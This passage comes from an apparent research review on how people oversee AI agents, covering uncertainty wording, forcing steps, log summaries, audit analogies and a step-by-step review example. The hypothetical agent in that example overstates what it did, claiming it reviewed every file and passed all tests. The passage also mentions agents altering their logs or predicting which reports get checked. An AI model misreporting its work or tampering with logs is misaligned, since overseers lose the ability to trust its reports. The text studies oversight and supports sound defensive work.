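In an agent's summary, the equivalent would be a link from "all tests pass" to the log entry for the test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claim about a result that no logged action verified. They didn't test this with users.

An AI tool's wording can also help people judge its answers. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), people used an AI search tool to answer medical questions. When the tool began an answer with "I'm not sure, but", they agreed with it less often and were more accurate. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant. Such phrases can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the AI expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

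General warnings help less than specific ones. In a randomised trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't detectably change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. But across three kinds of task, people caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. A system card could supply that description, particularly if the interface displayed the relevant sentence during the task.

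These features can also make people warier of good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues (2025) gave 400 people an AI's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. They tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words, and implying an answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each feature reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but the features generally didn't help people rely on the AI only when it was right. In some versions, people became more confident after deciding badly.

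### Making people think first

Some interfaces force people to think before they can accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs on decisions about food. People had to click to see the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or make their own decision first. Taken together, the designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

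Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps by having 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed there. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

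According to the study's abstract, the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. It led to significantly less overreliance than the what-if question, but not significantly less than clicking "Proceed". A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumptions question to less accurate judgements than clicking "Proceed". It also contradicts the raw figures on another point, because it found that people were more accurate on the tasks with errors. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in this second analysis. Until they clear this up, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

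The drawbacks seem to have been modest. Neither overall mental workload nor the rate at which people wrongly rejected good drafts differed significantly between the groups, and that rate was lowest with the assumptions question. People rated doing both exercises as more helpful than doing either alone, but those who did both were not significantly more accurate.

Writing down a judgement before a chat is also a forcing step, and Buçinca's third design comes close to it. But the students in Jones and colleagues' third experiment recorded their answers beforehand, and many still gave up a correct one after talking to the AI. A written judgement may do more to show that someone changed her mind than to prevent it. It is most likely to be independent if she writes it before reading the agent's summary, because the summary is already an argument for accepting the work.

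### Logs that people can use

Putting the log beside the chat won't help if people can't find the errors in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a tech company used an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket, so it guessed, and only three of the users noticed.

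The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the log. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers tested each format on different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

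Finally, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and had twelve new participants use both this interface and the ordinary log. When they recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but the published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain came from two right answers that people had rejected when using the old one.

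The new interface also raised people's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The checklist may have contributed, because it showed a green tick whenever the agent reported meeting a requirement, even if it hadn't. Neither interface let people question the agent, and three participants asked for a chat so that they could.

Other tools also save time. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a study in which a purpose-built viewer saved eight people 74 seconds per question when they looked up what an agent had produced.

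An AI can help compare an agent's report with the log. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which gives a model detailed instructions for checking each claim. Their figures imply that, of 1,000 claims like those they tested, about 205 would be false or unsupported. The tool would catch about 178 of these and wrongly flag 18 good claims. The same model, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, would catch 122 and wrongly flag 33. The detailed instructions therefore made the model more accurate, rather than just more likely to flag claims. However, the same team built the tool and labelled the claims, which may have biased the results in its favour.

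### How auditors and courts combine talk with paper

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard AS 1105, *Audit Evidence*, asking a company's staff is not sufficient evidence by itself. If a manager says the warehouse holds 10,000 tyres, the auditor might count some of them or check the invoices. The standard also generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

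An agent's summary is like a manager's answer to an auditor. The diff and the log are like the stock and the invoices the auditor can inspect, and a reviewer who runs the tests herself is doing what auditors call reperformance.

A lawyer cross-examining a witness can use documents as exhibits, and a transcript preserves the answers. If the witness gave a different account under oath before the trial, the lawyer can read it aloud and ask about the difference. The documents help the lawyer ask specific questions and recognise false answers.

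Both comparisons have limits. Unlike a witness, an AI doesn't risk prosecution if it lies. Courts also usually have an opposing lawyer, and opponents helped judges in the debate experiments, but a reviewer of an agent's work often has nobody in that role.

A human witness may remember things that no document contains, but an AI agent may only be repeating the log of its actions, so a match between its answer and the log isn't independent confirmation. The log may be incomplete, and an agent with enough access might be able to alter it. An auditor can ask a company's bank to confirm a balance, but for many of an agent's actions there is no outside party to ask.

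### One review, step by step

Suppose a hospital's prescribing software doesn't warn doctors about combining Paxlovid with verapamil. An AI agent is assigned to review all 40 files of drug-interaction rules and add any missing warnings. It reports in the chat that it has reviewed every file, added the warning and passed all the tests. A careful review of the agent's work might go as follows.

1. The reviewer reads the log and the diff before the summary. She finds that the agent opened 31 of the 40 files, added the warning and ran the tests, but then edited the warning again.
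2. She writes down her verdict: "Reject, 85% sure. Nine files not opened. No tests since the last edit."
3. She asks the agent which log entries show it reading the other nine files, and which show a test after the last edit.
4. The agent points to entry 12, a search through all 40 files, and says it has just run the tests again. She looks up both. The new test run is there, as entry 61, with no failures. The search is there too, but it looked only for the word "verapamil". It would have missed a rule that named the drug's whole class, calcium channel blockers.
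5. She records what changed: "Tests: objection withdrawn because of entry 61. Files: objection stands because the search was too narrow. Still reject."

The agent's answer about the search was true and would have sounded sufficient in conversation, but the reviewer could see from the log why it was insufficient. The chat also helped by leading her to an entry she had overlooked and prompting a new test run.

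The evidence behind the five steps varies.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Read the log before the summary | Indirect evidence: summaries often contain false claims, but these studies didn't test the order of reading |
| Write down a verdict | Some experimental support from Buçinca and colleagues, though many people in Jones and colleagues' experiment still gave way |
| Ask for specific log entries | Analogy with cross-examination |
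| Check each answer against the log | Analogy with auditing, and indirect support from experiments on links to sources |
| Record what changed and why | Analogy with auditors' working papers and court transcripts |

Researchers could test the whole procedure by planting errors in some agents' work but not others', then comparing reviewers who followed all five steps with those who only read the log or only chatted with the agent. They should measure the errors caught, the good work rejected, and the time spent.

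If each review took 20 minutes, a reviewer could complete only 24 in an eight-hour day. Developers may also resist constant checking. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, but 11 wanted agents to check in only at key milestones. A hospital could use the full procedure for every change that affects prescriptions and for a random sample of other changes. Random selection would stop an agent from predicting which of its reports a reviewer will check.
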